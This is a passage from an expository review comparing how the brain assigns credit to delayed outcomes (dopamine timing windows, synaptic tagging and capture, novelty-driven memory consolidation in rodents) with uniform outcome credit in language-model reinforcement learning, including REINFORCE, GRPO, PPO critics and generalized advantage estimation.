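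Urakubo, Yagishita and colleagues (2020), in *Signaling models for dopamine-dependent temporal contiguity in striatal synaptic plasticity*, propose instead that the pairing and dopamine signals meet before they reach PKA. PKA activity in the spines depended on the delay between pairing and dopamine, whereas a pure dopamine signal would not depend on when the pairing happened. PKA activity also closely followed spine growth (a rank correlation of 0.94).

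Their candidate for the meeting point is adenylate cyclase 1 (AC1), an enzyme that makes cyclic AMP. It becomes active only when it receives both a calcium signal from the pairing and a signal from the dopamine receptor. A drug that inhibits AC1 blocked PKA activity in the spines. Calcium acts on AC1 slowly, after an initial interval with no response, while the dopamine signal comes and goes quickly. A simplified version of the model needs only two equations:

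τ dC/dt = Ca(t − T) − C

AC1 activity = C(t) × DA(t)

Ca is the calcium signal, C is its delayed effect on AC1, and DA is the dopamine signal. The initial interval T is 0.3 s and the time constant τ is 2 s. As in the three-factor rule, the model multiplies a trace (C) by a third factor (DA), but here the trace appears only after a delay.

For a one-second pairing and a 0.3 s burst of dopamine, the equations give no AC1 activity if both start together, because the burst is over before C begins to rise. Compared with a burst at the end of the pairing, a burst 0.4 s earlier produces 58% as much total activity, one 1 s later produces 75% and one 4 s later produces 17%. The simplified model thus produces a lopsided window that favours late dopamine, though it peaks later than the experiment did and leaves some activity at 4 s, when the spines no longer grew. Urakubo and colleagues also built a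 detailed model of the individual reactions, which reproduced the measured window for PKA.

In the detailed model, PKA indirectly inhibits an enzyme that would otherwise turn CaMKII off. Dopamine at the right moment therefore lets CaMKII activity build up and enlarge the spine. In this model, the mark is calcium-primed AC1, and CaMKII activity is a result of the coincidence. Both accounts explain why the window closes quickly on the dopamine side. Thin dendrites contain a lot of phosphodiesterase, which breaks down cyclic AMP before it can accumulate.

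Cyclic AMP also seems to mediate the third factor's effect outside the striatum. In the cortex, He and colleagues converted the strengthening trace by raising cyclic AMP directly, without noradrenaline. In the hippocampus, Brzosko and colleagues reproduced the effect of dopamine with forskolin, a drug that makes cells produce cyclic AMP, and blocked it with a PKA inhibitor. Conversion in the cortex also depends on where the receptors are. Peptides that detached them from proteins at the synapse stopped the conversion of both traces, but not a form of plasticity that needs no added noradrenaline or serotonin.

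Researchers agree less about what marks a synapse as eligible. He and colleagues note that their strengthening trace fades at about the same rate as CaMKII activity. Shindou and colleagues favour a type of glutamate receptor that lets calcium through and that became more common at the synapse for a few seconds after pairing. Blocking these receptors prevented strengthening, but they were still elevated at 4 s, when dopamine could no longer strengthen the synapse. Their presence alone therefore cannot make a synapse eligible.

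The striatal results also conflict on whether strengthening requires NMDA receptors, another route for calcium. Yagishita's group found that it did, and Shindou and colleagues found that it did not. Shindou and colleagues point out that electrical stimulation in some earlier studies accidentally released dopamine, and that an NMDA blocker reduced this release by about half in one such procedure. A blocker might therefore have removed dopamine, the third factor, instead of the trace. This explanation fits those earlier studies better than Yagishita's, which used light to release both glutamate and dopamine.

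### The measured windows on one clock

The table counts every delay from the end of the pairing. For the plateau potentials, it counts from the input to the plateau.

| Experiment | Region | Third factor | Delays that worked | Delays that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yagishita and colleagues | Striatum (nucleus accumbens) | Dopamine | −0.4 to +1 s | −2 s, +4 s |
| Shindou and colleagues | Striatum (dorsomedial) | Dopamine | +2 s | −2 s, 0 s, +4 s |
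| He and colleagues, strengthening | Cortex | Noradrenaline | 0 s, +5 s (about half the effect) | +10 s |
| He and colleagues, weakening | Cortex | Serotonin | 0 s, +2.5 s | +5 s |
| Brzosko and colleagues | Hippocampus | Dopamine | Within 1 min | +10 min (weakening erased, no strengthening), +30 min |
| Bittner and colleagues | Hippocampus | Plateau potential | About −2 to +4 s | Longer gaps in either direction |

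The results of the two striatal experiments are consistent, and if both are right, the window closes somewhere between 2 and 4 s. That is close to the 0.2 to 2 s that theorists had predicted for learning simple actions. In the cortex, the trace for weakening synapses is only slightly longer, but the trace for strengthening them lasts well beyond the predicted range.

Most of the disagreement about whether dopamine works when it is simultaneous with pairing arises because "simultaneous" can describe different timings. Foncelle, Mendes and colleagues (2018), in *Modulation of Spike-Timing Dependent Plasticity*, report that simultaneous dopamine worked in Yagishita's experiment, whereas Urakubo and colleagues assume in their model that it fails. If dopamine and pairing start together, the 0.3 s burst ends before most of the ten pairs, and this case falls outside the published window. If the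 burst starts in the middle of the train, dopamine and pairing overlap, and this timing worked best. Both descriptions can therefore be correct. Experiments that keep dopamine in the fluid throughout can't settle whether simultaneous dopamine works, because the dopamine is also present after each pairing.

The experiments disagree about dopamine that starts just as the pairing ends. It enlarged the spines in Yagishita's experiment but had no significant effect in Shindou's. The 0.3 s interval in Urakubo's model does not explain the difference, because the dopamine that Shindou and colleagues released took 0.4 s to peak, by which time the interval was over. With the model's values and a brief calcium signal, the trace at that peak would be about 2.7 times as large as at the peak of a pulse released 2 s later. The model therefore predicts a stronger effect at 0 s than at 2 s, the opposite of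 what Shindou and colleagues found. Synapses in the dorsomedial striatum may take longer to become eligible, or the groups tested at 0 s may have been too small to detect a real effect. Testing delays of 0.5 and 1 s in more neurons would help to distinguish these explanations.

### From slices to living animals

A slice has lost most of its normal input, and the stimulation is far more regular than the brain's own activity. He et al. acknowledge that high concentrations of noradrenaline from a pipette may not resemble conditions in a living brain, and their experiments with light address only that problem. The measurements also come from different kinds of synapse, at different ages, with different third factors, so averaging them into one time constant for the brain would be a mistake.

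Sosis and Rubin (2025), in *Distinct dopaminergic spike-timing-dependent plasticity rules are suited to different functional roles*, say that relatively little is known about how plasticity works even in the striatum, especially in the lower parts thought to represent value. They simulated three versions of the dopamine rule on two tasks, choosing actions and estimating the value of rewards, and none did well at both. They predict that different regions use different rules. Neurons with D2, the other main type of dopamine receptor, already seem to respond in the opposite way to those with D1. In Urakubo and colleagues' model of D2 neurons, a brief dip in dopamine after pairing strengthens their synapses. This would let the brain learn from an omitted reward even though dopamine concentration can't go below zero.

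Some evidence comes from whole animals. In anaesthetised rats, Fisher and colleagues paired activity in the cortex and striatum and followed it with a delayed sensory stimulus and stimulation of a dopamine region. Shindou and colleagues accept that the resulting changes were consistent with an eligibility trace, but object that the striatal neurons kept receiving a barrage of input during the delay, so the experiment had no silent period for a trace to bridge. Hong, Mesik and colleagues (2022), in *Norepinephrine potentiates and serotonin depresses visual cortical responses by transforming eligibility traces*, reported that noradrenaline (norepinephrine) and serotonin had the same opposite effects in the visual cortex of living animals as in the slices. The treadmill experiments of Bittner and colleagues show that activity several seconds in the past can gain credit in an awake, moving animal,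 although the signal was a plateau potential and not a reward.

Work on the striatum of living animals has added a condition that the standard equations leave out. In *Coincidence of cholinergic pauses, dopaminergic activation and depolarisation of spiny projection neurons*, Yanfeng Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that synapses strengthened only when three things coincided: dopamine neurons fired in a burst, neighbouring cells that release acetylcholine paused, and the receiving neuron was depolarised, meaning closer to firing than usual. If the neuron was not depolarised while dopamine was present, its synapses weakened.

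This would restrict the effect of a widely broadcast signal to a smaller set of neurons. It would also make credit depend on both the trace and the neuron's activity when the reward arrives. If the neurons that drove a rat's lever press are no longer active when the food drops, a burst of dopamine could weaken the synapses that helped produce the press, unless something keeps those neurons depolarised during the delay.

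## Synaptic tagging and capture: marks that last about an hour

Long-term potentiation strengthens a synapse. In the hippocampus, it has an early form, which fades after about three or four hours, and a late form, which can last for days or weeks in a living animal. The late form normally requires the neuron to make new proteins, and it makes most of them in the cell body, far from its synapses. A single hippocampal neuron can have more than 10,000 synapses, yet only the recently active ones keep their extra strength, so the proteins must somehow take effect only at those synapses.

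Uwe Frey and Richard Morris proposed an explanation, synaptic tagging and capture, in *Synaptic tagging and long-term potentiation* (1997). Weak stimulation strengthens a synapse for a few hours and also sets a synaptic tag, a temporary mark that requires no new proteins. Strong stimulation of other synapses on the same neuron, or a chemical signal such as dopamine, prompts the neuron to make proteins, which spread through the cell with no particular destination. A tagged synapse captures some of them and stays strengthened. If the tag fades before any proteins arrive, the synapse returns to its old strength. Capture doesn't depend on why the neuron made the proteins, so a tagged synapse can use proteins made in response to activity elsewhere.

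### Two inputs to the same neurons

Frey and Morris tested the idea in hippocampal slices. They placed two electrodes so that each stimulated a separate set of fibres leading to the same group of neurons. Weak stimulation was a single train of rapid pulses, and strong stimulation was a series of such trains. Weak stimulation alone produced only early potentiation, but it produced late potentiation if the other set of fibres had already received strong stimulation.

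In a second test they used anisomycin, a drug that stops cells from making proteins. They stimulated the first input strongly, added the drug 35 minutes later, and stimulated the second input strongly 25 minutes after that. Strong stimulation normally produces only early potentiation when anisomycin is present, but this time the second input also showed late potentiation. The neurons could not have made new proteins for it, so it must have used proteins made in response to the first stimulation. That would be impossible if each protein left the cell body already assigned to one synapse, or if each synapse depended on proteins made locally for its own use.

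In *Weak before strong* (1998), Frey and Morris reversed the order and gave the weak stimulation first. Early potentiation still turned into late potentiation when the strong stimulation followed five minutes to an hour later. The effect was smaller at two hours and absent at four. The earlier results could also be explained without tags, if the proteins spread to every synapse and made it easier to strengthen. But that explanation requires strong stimulation to come first, so it cannot explain how later strong stimulation preserved a change that was already fading.

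Chong, Ang and Sajikumar (2025), in *Beyond boundaries*, found that the longest workable gap between weak and strong stimulation depends greatly on which comes first. In mouse slices, weak stimulation of one input produced a lasting change if it came half an hour before strong stimulation of the other, but not if it came three hours before. When the strong stimulation came first, weak stimulation still worked nine hours later, leaving the synapses at 149% of their original strength, compared with 105% for weak stimulation alone. The proteins apparently remain available for much longer than the tag lasts. However, after the nine-hour gap the experimenters followed the weakly stimulated input for only about three hours, an hour less than in the comparison group, so the experiment provides little evidence about how long the change would have lasted.

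Chong and colleagues also found some support for the lower-threshold explanation. The effect of a 14-pulse train normally disappeared within 30 minutes. The same train produced lasting potentiation when it followed strong stimulation of the other input, but not when it came before. Strong stimulation may therefore make neighbouring synapses easier to tag or strengthen, as well as supplying them with proteins. The nine-hour window could reflect either effect, or both.

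### A weak shock and an unfamiliar box

If tagging works the same way in a living animal, an unrelated experience should be able to preserve a memory that would otherwise fade. In *Induction of Long-Term Memory by Exposure to Novelty Requires Protein Synthesis* (2007), Moncada and Viola placed rats on a platform and gave them a weak electric shock when they stepped down. A rat that remembers the shock waits longer before stepping down again. Rats that received only this training hesitated 15 minutes later, but not after an hour or the next day. Other rats received the same training and also spent five minutes exploring an unfamiliar box.

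| When the rat explored the unfamiliar box | Memory of the shock next day |
|---|---|
| 2 hours before training | No |
| 1 hour before | Yes |
| 30 minutes before | No |
| Immediately after | No |
| 15 minutes after | Yes |
| 1 hour after | Moderate |
| 2 hours after | No |

The box had to be new to the rats, since those that had explored it for half an hour the previous day gained nothing from a second visit. The benefit also depended on new proteins. Infusing anisomycin, which blocks protein synthesis, into the hippocampus right after the exploration removed it. Moncada and Viola then applied the logic of the 1997 slice experiment to a stronger shock, which normally leaves a memory that lasts until the next day. Anisomycin given just before the training abolished this memory, but rats that had explored an unfamiliar box an hour before the training remembered the shock despite the drug.

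An hour after the weak shock, the rats no longer behaved as if they remembered it, but exploring the box then still gave them some memory of the shock the next day. The tag may therefore last longer than the memory's visible effect on behaviour.

The failures at the shortest gaps are harder to explain. If a fading tag only had to overlap with a supply of proteins, exploration immediately after training should have worked at least as well as exploration 15 minutes later. Moncada and Viola suggest that exploration produces a rhythm of hippocampal activity that can prevent or erase tags for a while. Slice experiments offer some support for this, but Moncada and Viola did not test it in their rats.

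Anisomycin is also less precise than these experiments require. *Long-Lasting LTP Requires Neither Repeated Trains for Its Induction Nor Protein Synthesis* (2012) reports that a single train of pulses produced long-lasting potentiation without new proteins. It also cites evidence that anisomycin, at doses that block memory, severely reduces electrical activity in the hippocampus. Rats might therefore forget because the drug silenced their neurons. That would explain the amnesia after the strong shock, but it would not so easily explain why exploring a new box an hour earlier let rats remember the shock.

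The effect extends beyond shocks and the hippocampus. In *Behavioral tagging is a general mechanism of long-term memory formation*, Ballarini, Moncada and colleagues (2009) found it in three other tasks. One of them, learning to avoid a taste, does not depend on the hippocampus.

### Dopamine from an unexpected source

Moncada and Viola also abolished the benefit of novelty by blocking D1 and D5 dopamine receptors in the hippocampus. This alone does not show that dopamine triggers protein synthesis, because the same dose stopped rats from becoming familiar with a new box. The drugged rats may not have registered the box's novelty in the usual way.

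Takeuchi, Duszkiewicz and colleagues (2016), in *Locus coeruleus and dopaminergic consolidation of everyday memory*, looked for the source of the dopamine. Their mice dug for food in sand-filled wells, and the food was in a different well each day. After a small reward, the mice remembered the right well for an hour but had forgotten it by the next day. If they spent five minutes in a box with an unfamiliar floor half an hour after finding the food, they still remembered the well 24 hours later.

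The expected source was the ventral tegmental area, whose dopamine neurons respond to unexpected rewards. The other candidate was the locus coeruleus, a small group of cells in the brainstem best known for releasing noradrenaline. Novelty increased firing in most recorded neurons in both areas, but more strongly in the locus coeruleus, which also sends far more fibres to the hippocampus. When the experimenters used light to activate the locus coeruleus for five minutes in mice resting in their home cages, the memory survived until the next day. Activating the ventral tegmental area had no significant effect.

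Blocking D1 and D5 receptors in the hippocampus abolished the effect of the light, but blocking a major class of noradrenaline receptors did not. The simplest explanation is that fibres from the locus coeruleus release dopamine along with noradrenaline. Infusing an anaesthetic into the ventral tegmental area left the benefit of novelty intact. Takeuchi and colleagues could not rely on light to silence the locus coeruleus, because its neurons fired in a burst as soon as the light went off. Instead they injected clonidine, which inhibits the locus coeruleus but also acts elsewhere in the body, and the benefit of novelty disappeared. The evidence that activity in the locus coeruleus is enough to preserve a memory is therefore stronger than the evidence that novelty requires it.

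Takeuchi and colleagues emphasise that the unfamiliar floor did not change the food the mice could expect. Dopamine can therefore help preserve a memory without signalling a reward prediction error. *Novelty and Dopaminergic Modulation of Memory Persistence* (2019) proposes that the ventral tegmental area responds to novelty that resembles past experience, while the locus coeruleus responds to experiences with little connection to the past.

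### Tagging as a three-factor rule

Gerstner and colleagues argue that tagging fits the three-factor framework, with the tag serving as the eligibility trace and a signal such as dopamine as the third factor. They point out two differences from learning with eligibility traces. The tag lasts about an hour instead of about a second. Stimulation in a slice also strengthens the synapse within minutes, before any third factor takes effect, whereas the standard equations leave the weight unchanged until the third factor arrives.

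More elaborate models deal with the second difference by giving each synapse a temporary and a stable component. A minimal version, for a tag h that starts at 1, is:

dh/dt = −h/τ_h

ds/dt = h × P(t)

change in strength = h + s

Here s is the stable component and P is the supply of proteins. The second equation has the same form as the three-factor weight equation, with P in place of M. If no proteins arrive, s stays at zero and the synapse returns to its old strength as h fades.

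If the protein supply also fades exponentially, with time constant τ_P, the stable change in this model shrinks with the gap Δ as exp(−Δ/τ_h) when the weak stimulation comes first and as exp(−Δ/τ_P) when the strong stimulation comes first. With a tag time constant τ_h of one hour, 37% of the effect remains at a gap of one hour, 14% at two hours and 2% at four, roughly in line with what Frey and Morris observed. Proteins that outlast the tag would produce the lopsided window that Chong and colleagues found.

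In Izhikevich's model, by contrast, the trace outlasts the dopamine. Dopamine released a second after the pairing has 37% of the effect it would have at the same moment, but dopamine released a second before has less than 1%. This makes sense for a reward, which must come after its cause. With tagging, an event can also preserve a change that happens after it, even though the change cannot have caused the event. *Cell-type-specific optogenetic stimulation of the locus coeruleus induces slow-onset potentiation* (Tse, Privitera and colleagues, 2023) reports this effect in rats. Activating the locus coeruleus preserved the memory of a food location whether it was done 45 minutes before the rats learned the location or 30 minutes afterwards.

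The comparison also depends on what triggers protein synthesis. A dopamine signal for novelty can qualify as a third factor, because a third factor can signal surprise as well as reward. Strong stimulation of a second input in a slice also releases dopamine, but it carries no feedback about the network's performance because an experimenter chose when to deliver it. The supply of proteins also can't be negative, as M can after a disappointing outcome, and a lack of proteins only lets a temporary change fade.

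### Assigning credit and keeping the change

Tse and colleagues argue that forming a memory and retaining it depend on different things. Credit assignment determines which synapses an outcome should change, and in which direction. Consolidation, the process that makes a memory last, determines which of those changes survive. In Takeuchi's experiment, the mice learned where to dig by finding the food. The unfamiliar floor carried no information about the food, but it determined whether they still remembered the place the next day.

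Experiments in rodents support this separation. *Memory persistence enhancement by post-learning moderate exercise requires de novo protein synthesis* (2025) found that exercise after learning made a memory last, provided the hippocampus could make new proteins. *Impairment of novelty-dependent hippocampal behavioural tagging in Septin5-deficient mice* (2026) compared normal mice with mice that lacked the protein Septin-5. Half an hour after five minutes of training, both groups showed some recognition of a familiar object, although in the mice without Septin-5 it fell just short of statistical significance. Neither group recognised the object the next day. Exploring a new place half an hour after training preserved the memory in normal mice but not in those without Septin-5, which suggests that the effect of novelty depends on Septin-5 much more than the initial learning does.

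The evidence in people is much thinner. *No effect of novel exploration on the consolidation of extinction learning* (2025) notes that few studies have tried to extend these findings from animals to people. It tested whether exploring something new would help people remember that a former warning sign no longer predicts anything bad (extinction learning), and found no benefit. Extinction may be a special case, but the null result is a reason not to assume that any novel experience will preserve any recent human memory.

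If tagging works as the rodent experiments suggest, it preserves changes at any of the neuron's synapses tagged within the past hour or so, whether or not they contributed to a reward. In the earlier rat example, the lever press and the grooming came 0.8 seconds apart, and the grooming synapses gained more on that trial. After an hour, two one-hour tags set 0.8 seconds apart differ by only about 0.02%. If both events set tags on the same neurons, proteins that arrive later will preserve both changes almost equally well, including the mistaken larger gain at the grooming synapses.

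This need not bias learning in the long run. Suppose one hour in ten contains a novel event, unrelated to what the rat has just done, that fully preserves every tagged change. Each change then has the same one-in-ten chance of lasting, so the lasting changes average a tenth of the original ones, in the same proportions. But the result is noisier, because a misleading change can survive while a better-founded one fades. If novel events tend to follow particular kinds of experience, the proportions change too, and the brain will retain more of what it learned around surprises, including things unrelated to them.

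## Uniform outcome credit in language-model training

The software that trains a language model on outcomes stores the whole answer, so it needs no eligibility trace or synaptic tag. For each token, backpropagation computes the score, which is the gradient of the token's log-probability. The training algorithm multiplies each score by a number and adds the results to the parameters. Under uniform outcome credit, that number is the same for every token in the answer.

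### Williams's REINFORCE rule

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, studied networks of units that choose their outputs at random and all receive the same reward signal. After each trial, every weight w changes by

Δw = α (r − b) e, with e = ∂ ln g/∂w

where r is the reward, b is the baseline, α sets the speed of learning and g is the probability of the output that the unit produced. Williams called e the "characteristic eligibility" of the weight, and it is the same quantity as the score. For a simple unit that outputs 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, e equals (y − p)x, where y is the output and x is the input on that connection. If p is 0.9, an output of 1 gives 0.1x and an output of 0 gives −0.9x. Weighted by how often each output occurs, the two cancel.

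Williams named rules of this form REINFORCE and proved that, when α is the same for every weight, the average weight change follows the gradient of the expected reward. The baseline can be anything that does not depend on the unit's current output. Following the gradient on average does not guarantee success. A simple version with two actions and no baseline always has some chance of settling permanently on the worse action.

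When the reward comes only at the end of an episode of k steps, the rule becomes

Δw = α (r − b) [e(1) + e(2) + … + e(k)]

Each connection needs to store only a running total of its eligibilities, which does not decay before the reward arrives. Williams reported that this version was especially slow and found that unsurprising, since it spreads credit or blame "uniformly over all past times".

Williams also showed that if only the output units are random, backpropagation can compute the eligibility of every weight that leads to them. Language models meet this condition, since the only random step is sampling each token.

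### Why every token gets the same multiplier

For a prompt x, let R(y) be the outcome reward of answer y. The average reward is a sum over all possible answers:

J = Σ π(y | x) R(y)

Changing the model's parameters changes the probabilities π but not the rewards. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

∇J = Σ π(y | x) R(y) ∇log π(y | x)

This sum covers too many possible answers to compute in full, but it is an average over answers that the model produces, so a few sampled answers give an unbiased estimate. The calculation doesn't require the gradient of R, so a program that returns only 1 or 0 can supply the reward.

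Since log π(y | x) is a sum with one term for each token, its gradient is the sum of the token scores s₁, s₂, …, s_L. One sampled answer therefore contributes

(R − b) (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_L)

Subtracting the baseline b leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the probabilities of all answers add up to 1 and the scores therefore average to zero. A good baseline also reduces the noise. Multiplying out the brackets gives every token the same factor, R − b. Uniform outcome credit therefore follows from trying to maximise the average of a single final reward, without any assumption that the tokens contributed equally to the result.

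As Feng points out, the basic formula credits actions even for rewards that came before them. Crediting each action only for later rewards corrects this, but it changes nothing when the only reward comes at the end, because every token comes before it.

A discount factor below 1 shrinks rewards that lie further in the future, so earlier tokens would receive less credit. With a factor of 0.99 per token, a token 1,000 places before the end would receive about 0.004% of the last token's credit. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* reports that developers commonly set the factor to 1, which means no discounting.

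Uniform credit is one of several unbiased ways to estimate the gradient. The baseline can also depend on the text before a token, so the multiplier can vary along the answer without changing the average update. Benefiting from this requires a good prediction of the reward at each point, which a critic is trained to provide.

### One GRPO update with eight answers

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model generates a group of answers to the same question, and the algorithm uses their average reward as the baseline. It then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards:

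advantage of answer i = (R_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Every token in the answer receives this advantage as its multiplier.

Suppose a model gives eight answers to a mathematics problem and three are correct. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625) = 0.484. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.625/0.484 = +1.29, and each wrong one has −0.375/0.484 = −0.77. Every token in a correct answer receives +1.29, whether it is part of a useful substitution, a false start or filler. Every token in a wrong answer receives −0.77, including those in sound steps.

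Including an answer's own reward in the group mean only makes the step slightly smaller, although it seems to break Williams's condition on baselines. With eight answers, subtracting the mean gives exactly seven-eighths of the difference between that reward and the average of the other seven. Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect. *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) writes GRPO's advantages in terms of the fraction of correct answers, q. For a correct answer the formula reduces to √((1 − q)/q), so a single correct answer in eight would get an advantage of +2.65. The division also gives a question with one correct answer in eight about 1.5 times the weight of a question with four. If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about correctness from that question.

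A uniform multiplier still produces different changes for different tokens. The network computes a raw number, called a logit, for each possible next token, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. The score of a chosen token with probability p, measured at its own logit, is 1 − p, the counterpart of Williams's y − p. The table gives the push on that logit in the eight-answer example, leaving out the learning rate and other common factors.

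| Probability of the chosen token | Score at its logit | Push in a correct answer | Push in a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.001 | +0.0013 | −0.0008 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.65 | −0.39 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | +1.03 | −0.62 |

A token that was almost certain, such as the second half of a long word, hardly affects the update. Most of the change comes from places where the model could easily have written something else. The size of the push depends on how uncertain the model was, not on whether the choice mattered. At even odds, choosing "so" over "therefore" produces as large a push on the logit as choosing between two methods of proof. Over many answers, the pushes on irrelevant choices tend to average out.

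The direction also differs from token to token, since each score points towards the parameter changes that would make its token more likely in that context. All tokens share the same parameters, so an update for one can raise or lower the probability of another, and a positive multiplier does not guarantee that a token becomes more likely. *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (2026) found that correct and wrong answers contained very similar proportions of tokens whose probabilities rose during training.

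### PPO's critic and the role of λ

GRPO is a simplified version of proximal policy optimization (PPO). It keeps PPO's clipping, which limits how far the model can move on one batch of answers. For each token, clipping uses the ratio of the new probability to the probability when the model generated the answer. Once this ratio has moved more than a set amount ε from 1 in the direction the advantage favours, the token stops contributing to the update. At the first update the ratio is exactly 1, so the rule is the same as REINFORCE with GRPO's advantage. Clipping may exclude some tokens from later updates on the same answers.

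Unlike GRPO, PPO normally uses a critic, a second model that predicts the final reward from a partial answer. Let V_t be its prediction just before token t. With no discounting and no reward before the end, each token has a prediction error:

δ_t = V_{t+1} − V_t, and for the last token δ_L = R − V_L

This is how much the expected reward rose or fell when the token appeared. Generalized advantage estimation, which John Schulman and colleagues proposed in 2015, combines a token's own error with the later ones:

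A_t = δ_t + λ δ_{t+1} + λ² δ_{t+2} + …

At λ = 0, each token gets only its own error. With λ between 0 and 1, later errors count too, but less the further away they are. At λ = 1 there is no decay, and the intermediate predictions cancel in pairs to leave

A_t = R − V_t

In this example, a correct solution has four steps, each treated as a single token. The critic's prediction starts at 0.4 and rises to 0.7 at the useful substitution. The correct final answer then receives a reward of 1. The last column uses a fixed baseline of 0.4.

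| Step | Prediction before and after | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | Uniform credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restate the problem | 0.4 → 0.4 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Make the substitution | 0.4 → 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Write some filler | 0.7 → 0.7 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Give the final answer | 0.7 → reward of 1 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

If the critic's predictions are exact, λ = 0 works best. It credits the substitution for raising the chance of success and gives the restatement and filler no credit. At λ = 1, the restatement gets as much credit as the substitution, and the multiplier varies only with the critic's prediction. If the critic predicted 0.4 throughout, the last two columns would be identical. GRPO amounts to λ = 1 with one prediction for the whole answer, except that it also divides by the standard deviation.

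The choice of λ therefore depends on how reliable the critic is. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes how DeepSeek trained its reasoning models, reports that most open-source versions of PPO use λ = 0.95. At that value, the final reward's direct contribution falls to 0.6% for a token 100 tokens before the end. In a 10,000-token answer, nearly all tokens would depend on the critic's predictions for credit from the outcome.

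Those predictions are hard to make for long reasoning. A model may abandon an early approach or correct an early mistake, so a poor beginning doesn't necessarily mean a wrong answer. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) measured the chance that a critic would rate a successful attempt above an unsuccessful attempt at the same problem, which would be 0.5 for guessing. The critic scored 0.60 after 1,024 tokens and 0.84 from 4,096 tokens on.

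A critic can still be useful once it has seen enough of an answer. *Unlocking the Critic* also replaced the outcome reward with a frozen critic's prediction at the last available token. With answers of up to 5,120 tokens, average accuracy was 47.2% to 47.4%, compared with 48.3% for PPO trained on the actual outcomes. But judging a nearly complete answer is easier than deciding which early token improved it, so this result provides little evidence about how useful the critic is for assigning credit to early tokens.

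*DeepSeek-R1* compares PPO and GRPO directly on MATH, a set of competition problems, using a model with 2.4 billion active parameters. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at λ = 0.95 but came close to it at λ = 1. Poor early predictions by the critic would explain this result. It doesn't show that decay is harmful in itself, since decay would do no harm with an exact critic. It is also a single comparison by the company that developed GRPO.

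Another reason to do without a critic is that it is usually about as large as the model it judges, so it adds a lot of memory and computation. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) argues that a critic can make up for some of this by providing token-level advantages from a single answer, whereas GRPO needs a group of answers. It describes critic-based training as still fragile, and proposes keeping the critic's predictions within the possible range of rewards and training the critic directly on observed outcomes. Since developers discard the critic after training, it can also be given information that the model doesn't have, such as the correct answer.

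### DeepSeek-R1 and current practice

DeepSeek first used GRPO on fairly short answers. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question, each of at most 1,024 tokens, and scored them with a learned reward model. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH.

*DeepSeek-R1* showed that the method also works on much longer answers. At each training step, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first of the paper's two models, produced 16 answers to each of 32 questions. Programs checked each answer's final result and format, but not whether its reasoning was sound. Answers could be up to 32,768 tokens long at first and 65,536 later. Over 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

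If the answers averaged 10,000 tokens, each step would involve about five million tokens but only 512 outcomes. VentureBeat reported that DeepSeek-R1 averaged 12,000 tokens per question on the 2025 AIME, and 23,000 after an update in May 2025. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's results show that uniform credit can teach a model to reason over thousands of tokens, but not how efficient it is, because DeepSeek did not train a comparable model with more selective credit.

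According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training with rewards, developers often run GRPO with far more answers per prompt than PPO. One reason is that GRPO depends on comparisons within a group of answers. In PPO the critic supplies the baseline, so additional answers to the same prompt may improve the baseline very little.

Other researchers have also found that a critic is often unnecessary. *ARCA* (2026) cites a 2024 comparison, *Back to Basics*, in which methods without a critic matched or outperformed methods with one when training on human preferences. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* finds that policy gradients without a critic dominate current practice. Nearly all the methods it surveys calculate credit from the complete outcome of an answer instead of intermediate predictions. It also notes arguments that critics may help with long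 tasks.

Those arguments matter more as models take on tasks with many separate actions. Zhang cites a software-engineering test in which a model averaged about 64 rounds of action and response and about 131,000 tokens per task. Under uniform credit, a disastrous command in the third round would receive the same penalty as each of the dozens of sensible commands after it. Zhang counts 56 core methods for assigning credit more precisely in papers published between January 2024 and July 2026.

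### When answers begin with the same words

*GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) proves that GRPO already gives some tokens more specific credit. A process reward model scores the individual steps of an answer. The proof depends on answers in the same group sharing a prefix, meaning they begin with the same tokens.

Suppose that four of the eight answers begin with "Let n be even", and that three of them are correct. The other four begin differently and are all wrong. Each token in the shared opening has the same score in all four answers, because it follows the same text. Adding the four contributions multiplies that score by

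3 × 1.29 − 0.77 = 3.10

or 0.77 per answer. One gets the same result by treating the opening as a separate step and giving it the average reward of the answers that contain it:

(0.75 − 0.375)/0.484 = 0.77

The opening therefore receives credit according to how often it led to success. Once the four answers diverge, the multiplier is again +1.29 or −0.77. If all eight answers began with the same words, the contributions to those words would cancel completely. Sullivan and Koller show that, for any group of answers, GRPO with outcome rewards has exactly the same objective as a version that credits shared openings in this way.

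The proof makes two assumptions. First, every token in the group must have equal weight. The original GRPO divides each answer's contribution by that answer's length, so tokens in short answers count for more. *PrAg-PO* (2026) reports that most training software now weights tokens equally. Second, training must make only one update per batch of answers, so that clipping has no effect. DeepSeek-R1's training instead divided 8,192 answers at random among 16 successive updates. Answers with the same opening could end up in different updates, and their contributions would then combine only approximately.

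The result is also trivial unless some answers share a prefix. Sullivan and Koller checked for this overlap while training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems. With six answers per question, only 12 of 6,700 groups lacked it, and with 36, none of 1,100 did. But a group can pass this test if just two of its answers have the same first token. The share of tokens inside common prefixes is more informative, and it increased sharply as the model's accuracy levelled off.

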